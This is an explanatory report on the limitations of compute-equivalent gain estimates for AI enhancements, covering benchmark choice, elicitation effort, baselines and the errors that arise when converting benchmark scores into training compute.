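# Limitations of compute-equivalent gain estimates: benchmarks, elicitation effort and baselines

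## What a compute-equivalent gain is and how it is calculated

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique improves an AI model. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. If a better prompt raises a model's test score as much as training with five times the compute would, the prompt has a CEG of 5 on that test. Forecasters use CEGs to separate the sources of AI progress, and people who write safety policies use them to estimate how much more capable a model may become after training.

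### Training, testing and improving a model

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The pieces are tokens, mostly words and fragments of words. What the model learns sits in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For models of the usual design, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, counted six operations per parameter per token:

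training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's digest, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A model that has only been pre-trained does little reliably except continue text. Developers usually then fine-tune it, training it much more briefly on chosen examples, such as instructions and good responses to them. Other techniques leave the parameters unchanged, such as putting solved examples into the prompt or running the model many times and keeping the best answer. Any of these techniques is called an enhancement when its gain is being studied. The model before the enhancement is called the base model, whether or not it has already been fine-tuned.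 Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, and it is counted separately from training compute.

Researchers test whether an enhancement helps by using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores depend on the model, but also on the wording of the prompt, the answer format and the sampling settings. Adjusting these so that the score reflects what the model can do is called elicitation.

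### Why training compute became the unit

Suppose one technique adds ten points on a mathematics test and another adds ten points on a test of general knowledge. We can't tell from this which technique helped more, because a point may be easy to gain on one test and very hard to gain on the other. Some benchmarks don't use points at all. Text prediction, for example, is often scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

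Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring other improvements in terms of training compute, because increasing it improves models fairly predictably across many tasks. According to rough figures in their survey, about 200 times as much pre-training raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by 20 points, and about 10 times as much raised the score on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, by 15. If scores rise by the same amount with every doubling of compute, a ten-point gain requires about 14 times as much compute on the mathematics test and less than 5 times as much on HotpotQA.

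A similar idea appeared earlier in research on reinforcement learning (training by reward), where a model's "intrinsic performance" meant the least training compute needed to reach its score. The CEG in its present form comes from the 2023 survey, which covered more than a dozen enhancements of five kinds.

| Kind | What changes | Example | CEG in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model learns to use outside programs | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions |
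| Prompting | The text given to the model | A few solved examples before the question | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests |
| Scaffolding | A program around the model lets it act in steps, use tools and keep notes | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on HumanEval, a programming test |
| Solution choice | The model writes many answers and a procedure picks one | A verifier that rates 100 candidate solutions | More than 26 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems |
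| Data | More or better material for fine-tuning | Orca, fine-tuned on explanations written by larger models | About 10 on a range of tests |

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5 and some exceeded 20, while the fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues argued that very few organisations can afford a frontier pre-training run but a great many can afford an enhancement, so others may make a model more capable after its developer releases it. They suggested a safety buffer, in which precautions start before a model reaches the capability level thought dangerous.

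The cost figure belongs to 2023. For the reasoning models that followed, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the extra training compute at most likely under 20%, a much looser ceiling. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI, and one of the survey's four authors worked there.)

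Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for the survey. They estimated the CEG of each enhancement from published results, using one paper per enhancement. They had little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall picture. That is reasonable for random errors, which partly cancel over a dozen cases, but less so for errors that lean one way. They identify one likely error of this kind, which is that researchers are more willing to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes their technique look good. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists the survey's result as "usually 5× to 30×" per enhancement and its method as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which seems about right.

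### The definition

Davidson and colleagues define the gain in four steps.

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to score *p\**.
4. Divide: CEG = *C′* / *C*.

A CEG of 1 means the enhancement had no effect, and a value below 1 means it made performance worse. The extra compute in step 3 is hypothetical, and the definition assumes it goes into more ordinary pre-training. Training specifically for the benchmark would raise the score with much less compute. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Forecasters use it to compare models made in different ways on a single scale.

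A CEG applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. If a calculator gives a model a CEG of 5 on a mathematics test, that does not mean the calculator is as useful overall as five times the pre-training, because more pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, while a calculator helps with arithmetic.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 3, because usually nobody has trained the model in question. Two conditions are meant to prevent a misleading estimate.

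One assumption is that all the models are trained compute-optimally. A developer can use a given amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more, and some splits waste much of the compute. *C* and *C′* should each be the least compute that reaches the score. Otherwise, part of the ratio comes from compute wasted on one side of the comparison.

The other condition is that the models come from one family, with the same architecture and training method, so that they differ only in size, amount of data and the enhancement. If the larger model was also trained on worse text, some of the small model's success may be due to its better text but be attributed to the enhancement.

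Published results rarely allowed comparisons between models that were both trained compute-optimally and from the same family. Davidson and colleagues say that many of their comparisons involved models that were not trained compute-optimally, and that two of their 13 estimates, those for Toolformer and Orca, compared models from different families.

### From published scores to a number

The survey's usual method gives a lower bound. It needs a smaller model with the enhancement that beats a larger model without it on the same benchmark. If plain models improve as their training grows, then a plain model would need more compute than that larger one to match the enhanced model's score. So

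CEG > (training compute of the larger plain model) / (training compute of the smaller enhanced model)

When several pairs of models qualified, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest ratio. They treated the ratio as a rough estimate instead of a bound when the enhanced model performed slightly worse than the larger one.

This method avoids having to guess how a model that doesn't exist would perform. It assumes that larger models perform better, which is occasionally false. In one set of results that the survey used, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, so the estimate for AQuA was meaningless.

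The bounds are also coarse, because they can only take values that the available model sizes allow. "More than 26" appears in the table above for two very different techniques, solved examples in the prompt and the verifier, because both estimates rely on the same pair of GPT-3 models, one of which had 26 times the training compute of the other. Similarly, the values 9 and 67 recur in the survey because Google's PaLM models came with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. True gains of 30 and 300 would both appear as "more than 26", so equal bounds are no evidence that two techniques are equally good.

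A point estimate requires scores for at least three plain models of different sizes. A scaling curve, *f*, fitted to those scores relates training compute to score. The CEG is the compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced model's score, *p\**, divided by *C*: CEG = *f*⁻¹(*p\**) / *C*. Epoch AI calls the CEG a standard way of valuing algorithmic innovations. It used such a curve to estimate that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a gain of roughly 9 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on a test of PhD-level science questions.

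### A worked example: verifying school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school math word problems, each needing two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues created it at OpenAI and used it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) to compare two methods, mainly on GPT-3 models that they describe as having 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The plain method was to fine-tune a model on 7,500 problems with written solutions, then have it write one solution to each test problem. The enhancement was to add a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. To train the verifier, Cobbe and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. In the test, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier chose the one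 it rated highest. Both methods used a calculator, so the calculator doesn't contribute to the difference between them.

With the full training set, the 6-billion model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion model. That is the pattern the lower bound requires, and what remains is to find the two training budgets. In the list that Brown and colleagues give, the only GPT-3 model near 6 billion parameters has 6.66 billion, and every model in the series saw 300 billion tokens:

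- smaller model: 6 × 6.66 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.20 × 10²² FLOP
- larger model: 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP
- ratio: about 26

So the CEG is more than 26. Cobbe and colleagues describe the boost as equal to about a 30-fold increase in model size, which is 175 divided by 6, rounded. Davidson and colleagues also write 175 over 6 but give the result as 26, when it is about 29. Their figure of 26 is still correct, because it is the ratio for the smaller model's actual size. The smaller model won only slightly, so the true CEG on this benchmark is probably not much higher than 26.

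This is among the cleanest within-family comparisons in the survey, but it doesn't meet the other condition. The large model was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter and the small one on about 45, while later research put the efficient ratio near 20. A model trained closer to that ratio could have matched the large model's score with less compute, so 26 is probably too high a bound on the gain as defined.

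A CEG estimate also holds only for a particular setup. When Cobbe and colleagues used small training sets, verification did no better than fine-tuning, so the same technique on the same test would have a CEG of 1 or less.

### Choices that the definition leaves open

Two careful people can follow the four steps and arrive at very different figures, because the steps leave a good deal to the estimator.

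Calculating a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) starts with choosing a benchmark, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Toolformer's CEG was above 20 on factual questions, but the model showed no significant gain in translation, even though its tools included a translation system.

The next step is to convert scores into compute, and the estimate can depend on how this is done. For one fine-tuning method on a hard mathematics benchmark, Davidson and colleagues got a gain of "more than 67" from a pair of models and 1,700 from a fitted line. The estimator must also choose a scale and a direction for the comparison. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains a CEG of 2 as reaching the same result with half the compute, whereas in the four steps the CEG is how much more compute the plain model would need. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same for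 small models as for large ones.

The evaluator must also decide how much effort to put into getting good performance from the base model. In the GSM8K study, a fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the final answer. An enhancement would appear to produce a much larger gain if measured from the lower score.

Researchers also choose the rest of the baseline, meaning everything else about the models without the enhancement and how they were trained and tested. The verifier's CEG of 26 is relative to fine-tuned models and would be different relative to models without fine-tuning. A later verifier with better training had a CEG of only about 8 because its baseline already included a verifier.

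The CEG formula does not include inference compute. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much inference compute as writing one, and researchers can report this increase alongside the CEG, adjust for it or leave it out.

Estimating the combined gain from several enhancements requires deciding whether to multiply their separate gains. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain is well below the product, but they couldn't check because too few studies had tested enhancements both separately and together.

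## Choosing the benchmark

The same enhancement can have a CEG of 1 on one benchmark and 40 on another. Some of this spread is real, because a technique may help a lot with one kind of task and do nothing for another. The rest comes from which tests and comparisons researchers choose to report, and these choices mostly raise the published figures.

### One technique, many gains

The 2023 survey contains several examples that show how widely the figures can vary. The models are now very old, so the figures themselves are mainly of historical interest.

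Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain ranged from about 1 in translation to above 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. On question answering, Davidson and colleagues found a lower bound of only 7, because they compared Toolformer with a larger model, OPT, that was trained with about 7 times as much compute.

The gain from retrieval varied even more. RETRO lets a model predict the next token using passages from a large text database that resemble what it has just read. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval predicted text better than a plain model with 7.5 billion. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so the CEG was about 43. On C4, a collection of web pages, it was 17. On two other datasets, Curation Corpus and LAMBADA, retrieval made almost no difference.

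The CEG of prompting techniques also varied by benchmark. Including solved examples in the prompt had a CEG of more than 26 on SuperGLUE but only about 2 on PhysicalQA and CoQA, two question-answering tests. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, had a CEG above 67 on a puzzle about joining letters. Davidson and colleagues then made a second estimate using another family of models and less mathematical tests, and got a CEG between 1.2 and 2 on seven of those tests. They attributed the drop partly to the tests and partly to the first family, in which some models had been trained on too little text for their size.

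If "almost no difference" counts as a CEG of 1, retrieval's CEGs on the four datasets are 1, 1, 17 and 43. Their geometric mean, the natural average for multipliers, is about 5. Someone could therefore use the same experiments to claim that retrieval is worth 43 times the compute or 5 times.

Newer techniques also produce uneven gains. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) tests a way to improve models that answer without reasoning first. On three benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge, it helped in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were typically between 0.1 and 3.2 points, but one small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, gained 15 points on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. A paper reporting only that combination would have made the technique look several times better than it usually is.

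A benchmark's scoring rule can affect the CEG, as can its questions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested small models of ten sizes, some of them fine-tuned on the answers to puzzles. This fine-tuning improved the score at every size when a model had one attempt per puzzle, but when it had sixteen attempts and needed only one to be right, the gain shrank as the models got larger. The same fine-tuning could therefore have quite different CEGs on the same puzzles, depending on how many attempts the tester allowed.

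### The estimate for reasoning models

Reasoning training is a more important case, because all the leading models now use it. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its CEG for Epoch AI in August 2025. They fitted a scaling curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models, using a sigmoid, an S-shape that flattens near the bottom and top of the scale. They then compared each reasoning model with its likely base model.

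The comparison used three tests: GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), MATH Level 5 (school competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (a mathematics contest). GPT-4o served as the base model for o1-preview, o1 at two levels of effort, and o3. The pairing with o3 is the most doubtful, because OpenAI may well have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

Anthropic's models provided a second set of pairs. Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This is plausible, since Anthropic described the new model without extended thinking as an upgraded version of the old one. They could not use other families because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Meta's Llama had no clear reasoning model, and there were no compute estimates for Google's Gemini.

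The compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think for up to 64,000 tokens, its CEG was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, but the Claude models gained more on MATH, so a fixed factor is unlikely to correct for the choice of benchmark.

Ho and Berg also looked at every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for such pairs. About 10% showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photo was taken, and a test of creative writing. Scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, and less where a task depends on images. But reasoning models also did notably better on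 VPCT, which tests physics through pictures, and on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers.

In real work, the share of tasks without a gain is probably higher than 10%. Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could also split the gain between training and extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would be roughly threefold from training multiplied by threefold from thinking. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so longer answers may explain some of the gain credited to training.

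In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord gets a much less equal result when he looks at the effect of scaling up each. For OpenAI's reasoning models, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible because reasoning training started from a very low base, so the first large increases were affordable and helped a lot, while later improvements of the same size took far more compute.

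Ho and Berg call several things about their own method "quite suspicious". They had little data, some models may have seen the test questions in training, and the choice of which models to pair was partly guesswork. Their curve also attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, although those models had better training methods too. It therefore underestimates how much extra compute a plain model would need to match the reasoning model, which makes the CEG too low. It seems fair to treat 10 as an order-of-magnitude estimate of the CEG for early reasoning models on mathematics and science tests.

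There seems to be no comparable estimate for 2026 models. The closest evidence is a trend on a composite index, described below. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This suggests that reasoning kept improving performance, but the trend doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes between models, such as in compute and data.

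### Where the spread comes from

Much of the variation across benchmarks arises because an enhancement helps more on some tests than on others. Retrieval, for example, presumably helps most when the database contains text similar to the test text. In such cases the high and low figures are both correct, but it is a mistake to quote either as the technique's overall gain.

Another cause is that people who invent a technique also choose where to test it. Davidson and colleagues note the temptation to report datasets and metrics that exaggerate a contribution. This can happen without dishonesty, since someone who builds a tool for mathematics will naturally test it on mathematics. But a reader who takes the result as typical will expect too much of the technique. The extreme case in the survey is InstructGPT. Its gain of more than 3,900 was based on human ratings, which were exactly what its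 training optimised, while many ordinary language tests showed no gain.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar inflates the scores of whole models. They split about twenty recent benchmarks into those on which at least one leading AI company had published a score and those on which none had. Models looked slightly more capable on the first set, by 0.12 units on the paper's scale. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large about a fifth of the time, so the result wasn't statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test can't rule out a bias of that size. By the paper's estimate of how capability rises with compute, 0.12 units is worth about a doubling of training compute.

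Small gains are also harder to measure than large ones. Researchers tend to publish comparisons with larger models when the results make their technique look good, and the gaps between available model sizes make small gains even harder to detect. With Google's PaLM models, an enhancement had to be equivalent to about eight or nine times the compute before an enhanced model could outperform the next larger unenhanced one. A technique with a true gain of 3 would usually yield no bound. Davidson and colleagues could sometimes use a near miss or a fitted curve instead, but their method still tends to miss small gains. Benchmarks on which extra training barely helps also bias the estimates upwards, because even a modest improvement on them looks like a huge CEG.

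The survey keeps the highest ratio on each benchmark. This is sound in principle because the ratios are lower bounds, so a gain that is more than 8 and also more than 17 is more than 17. On C4, however, those two figures came from retrieval models with 172 million and 425 million parameters, and the gain may be larger for the larger model. Scores are also noisy, so the more pairs a paper contains, the more likely the rule is to select one that looks good by luck. Davidson and colleagues did make some exceptions that lower the figures, such as using the best plain baseline where a paper had several.

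Favorable tests, missing comparisons and the highest-ratio rule therefore all raise a headline figure. Real differences between tasks don't consistently raise or lower it, but they mean that no single figure is right for all tasks.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

One remedy is to use many benchmarks instead of one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho and colleagues applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method has to work with most scores missing.

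Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

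A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions fit the known scores as well as possible. The models don't all need scores on the same tests. If some models have scores on tests A and B, and others on B and C, then B connects the two groups and puts all three tests on one scale. Educational testers use the same idea to compare students who sat different exams. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

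Nothing in this fit involves compute, so a CEG needs one more step. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Across three Llama families the slope of that line, *k*, averaged 0.168 in the paper's original units. The CEG of an enhancement that raises capability by Δ*C* is then

CEG = e^(Δ*C* / *k*)

Ho and colleagues don't publish CEGs for particular pairs of models, but these can be calculated from their figures. They put GPT-4o at 1.77 and o1, at high effort, at 2.28. The difference of 0.51 gives a CEG of about 21. The slopes of the separate Llama families range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would give CEGs from 13 to 70. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking, the same calculation gives about 4, with a range of 3 to 8. A composite scale removes the need to choose a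 single test, but the uncertainty is still large, and the calculation applies a slope from Meta's models to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Adding data on other families may be slow, because each family needs plain models at several sizes and, as Epoch AI says of its index, coverage of smaller models is "spottier".

The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they adopted it for simplicity, but it describes released models fairly well. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Some of this agreement is to be expected because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

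Some models' scores on particular benchmarks also differ clearly from what their overall capability predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second, much smaller dimension in the scores, which is high for models that are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Researchers disagree about how many dimensions there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three factors in language models with another that found only one.

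A composite CEG can also hide the effect of a narrow enhancement, even when benchmarks correlate well across released models. Those correlations arise largely because each new generation is better at nearly everything, whereas a narrow enhancement may improve only a few benchmarks. Suppose a tool has a CEG of 20 on 4 benchmarks out of 40 and no effect on the other 36. If every benchmark counts equally, the composite CEG is roughly 20^(4/40), or about 1.35. This fairly summarizes the tool's overall effect, but it greatly understates the gain for anyone interested mainly in those 4 benchmarks.

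The composite CEG also depends on the arbitrary way tasks are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. Splitting each of those 4 benchmarks this way would raise the composite CEG to 20^(8/44), or about 1.7, with no change to the tool.

Ho and colleagues left out models heavily optimised for one benchmark, including the many scaffolds built for SWE-bench Verified, because they feared that such systems would get unrepresentative capability scores. That is sensible for comparing models, but those scaffolds are enhancements, and because the index excludes them, it can't measure how much they improve capability.

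*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a different objection by comparing ECI to IQ, where a gain of 15 points needn't mean the same thing at different parts of the scale. This is more serious for trend lines than for CEGs. If some plain models score above the enhanced model and others score below it, stretching the scale moves all the scores together, and the matching amount of compute hardly changes. The objection matters for CEGs when someone has to extrapolate beyond the best plain model.

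Composite scales can also disagree. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The two models performed similarly on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking firm, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Using a composite is an improvement on using a single benchmark, but researchers still have to choose which collection of benchmarks to use.

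### What to test and what to report

Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments on benchmarks that the researchers specify beforehand. The plan should include the scoring rule and the number of attempts, and researchers should report every planned test, even if it shows no gain. A test is useless if the plain model already scores close to 0% or 100%. To address a similar problem, the Epoch AI index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Researchers measuring a CEG could set a rule like this for the plain model's scores, so that they can drop uninformative tests before seeing how the enhancement performed on them.

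The report should then give the CEG on every benchmark, along with the number of benchmarks that allowed no estimate and the reason. A median or geometric mean is useful next to the full list but can't replace it. For early reasoning models, "around 10 on mathematics and science tests, with a range of 1 to 100 and no gain on about a tenth of benchmarks" is only a few words longer than "10" and much harder to misuse.

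The tests also have to cover whatever the decision is about. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and models can rank differently on them. It reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of how a general benchmark can mislead. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the cyber version needed 34 extra ones. A new hacking tool could make a model far more dangerous while barely changing its general score. Anyone deciding whether to release that model would need the CEG on hacking tests, because an average over mathematics, writing and general knowledge would be almost useless. However, the domain versions can't show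 which skills are improving fastest, because Epoch AI scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

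## Converting a benchmark score into training compute

To convert a gain in points into compute, an evaluator has to know how fast the scores of plain models rise with training compute. A small error in that rate can greatly change the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

### The log-linear formula

The simplest assumption is that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, *m*. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the scores of plain models then form a straight line:

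score = *a* + *m* × log₁₀(*C*)

Suppose an enhancement adds *d* points to a model trained with compute *C*. A plain model matches it at the compute *C′* for which

*m* × log₁₀(*C′* / *C*) = *d*

so

CEG = *C′* / *C* = 10^(*d*/*m*)

If ten times the training compute adds 20 points to a benchmark score and the enhancement adds 10, the CEG is 10^(10/20), or about 3. More generally, if *r* times the compute adds *g* points and the enhancement adds *d* points, then CEG = *r*^(*d*/*g*).

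Because the slope is in the exponent, the same error in it distorts a large gain more than a small one. If the slope estimate is 20% too low, a true CEG of 3 comes out as 4, a true CEG of 100 as about 320, and a true CEG of 10,000 as 100,000.

Errors in *d* affect the CEG in the same way. A score near 50% on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the small number of questions alone. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 10 points, an error of that size is enough to double or halve the CEG.

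### Three estimates from the 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues used this formula for process supervision, a better way to train the verifiers that rate a model's solutions. A verifier trained only on final answers also learns to give high ratings to bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. With process supervision, the verifier learns from people's judgments of every step. This raised a score of 52% by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute and an ordinary verifier scored 72%, 20 points above the original 52%. The CEG is therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8.

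This estimate is fairly robust, although it uses only two baseline models. The enhanced score of about 60% lies between their scores, so the line doesn't have to be extended beyond the measured range. If the real gain were between 6 and 10 points, and the larger model had 100 to 400 times the smaller model's compute, the CEG would still be between 4 and 20.

The estimate for LATS, the agent that searches through possible actions, is much weaker. LATS scored 71 on HotpotQA and ReAct, an earlier agent, scored 32, so *d* was 39. Davidson and colleagues estimated the slope from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose scores differed by 15 points and whose training compute differed by a factor of about 10. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 10^(39/15), or about 400.

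They call this figure very uncertain. If the two models had differed by 12 points, the CEG would be about 1,800, and if they had differed by 18, it would be about 150. The factor of 10 is a guess, because the exact training compute of the two models isn't known. A factor of 5 would give a CEG of about 66, and a factor of 20 would give about 2,400. The slope also comes from models that answered the questions directly, while the gain comes from comparing two agents, and agents may improve with compute at a different rate. The 39-point gain is also 2.6 times the gap between the plain models, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond them.

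The most extreme figures concern Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers with the mathematical notation left intact. Minerva could also write many solutions to a problem and submit the most common answer, which is known as majority voting. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of the plain PaLM models and got these gains:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning and majority voting |
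|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university course problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions) | 5 | 12 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5 | 6 |

They wrote that some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and suspected that the straight line was the wrong model. Nobody could test the largest estimate, a gain of 1.2 million times. Even the smallest PaLM model took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, and multiplying that by 1.2 million gives about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 450 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest training runs of 2025 likely passed.

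Much of the contrast between the CEGs for MATH (about 10^6.1) and GSM8K (about 10^0.8) comes from the exponent. The CEGs differ by a factor of about 200,000, but the gain on MATH was about 8 times as large when counted in tenfold increases of compute. MATH was also one of the two hardest tests for these models, and plain PaLM probably improved so slowly on it that the line was nearly flat.

The survey's summary table lists the combined gain on the two hardest tests as "> 2000". This figure must come from the fitted line, although the ">" makes it look like a lower bound. The largest PaLM model had only 67 times the compute of the smallest, so no direct comparison between them could show a gain of more than 67.

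### Floors, ceilings and flat curves

A score can't rise in a straight line forever, because every percentage scale has a floor and a ceiling. Scores more often follow an S-shape. Take an invented benchmark on which

score = 100% / (1 + e^(−2*x*))

where *x* counts tenfold increases in compute from the level that gives 50%. Plain models trained with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute then score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Suppose an enhancement has a true CEG of exactly 10 at every size, so that it lifts each model to the score of the next plain model up. An evaluator has scores for only two neighboring plain models, draws a straight line through them and enhances the larger one:

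| Part of the curve | Scores of the two plain models | Enhanced score | CEG from the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the floor | 2% and 12% | 50% | about 6,000 |
| Middle | 12% and 50% | 88% | 10 |
| Near the ceiling | 50% and 88% | 98% | about 2 |

When the plain models score near the floor, they haven't yet reached the steep part of the curve, so a straight line fitted to their scores greatly overestimates the compute needed for further progress. This probably happened with Minerva on MATH.

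Scores close to zero contain almost no information about where the steep part of an S-curve begins, so fitting an S-curve instead of a line doesn't solve the problem. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted an ordinary S-curve to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics contest. The curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. In another case, a standard fit to Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP was 13 points too low for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, which scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A CEG will be too low if the fitted curve rises too early, and too high if it rises too late.

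Van Adrichem and colleagues give models hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that small models score above zero. Their accuracy then rises smoothly as the hints get longer. The researchers fitted one curve to model size and hint level together, then used it to predict how models would score without hints. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The method hasn't yet been used to estimate CEGs, but it looks like the most promising way to get a usable slope on very hard tests. It needs a worked solution to every problem and can need repeated training runs. For one version of the method, the average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several runs for most model sizes and 10.2 with one run.

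In the middle of the curve, a straight line is usually adequate over a short distance. The slope can still vary there, because benchmark questions aren't evenly spread from easy to hard. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) examined 25 benchmarks and found that many have much larger gaps in difficulty than random selection would leave. A steadily improving model may gain few points while it crosses such a gap.

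Near the ceiling, a straight-line fit underestimates the CEG, as in the table. An S-curve of the right shape would recover the true value of 10, but only if the scores were very precise. If the enhanced model happened to score 97% instead of 98%, the estimate would drop to about 5, and at 99% it would rise to about 20. The ceiling may also be below 100%, since some popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabeled questions. If plain models level off at 90% and the enhanced model scores 95%, no amount of compute would bring a plain model to the same score, so the CEG is undefined.

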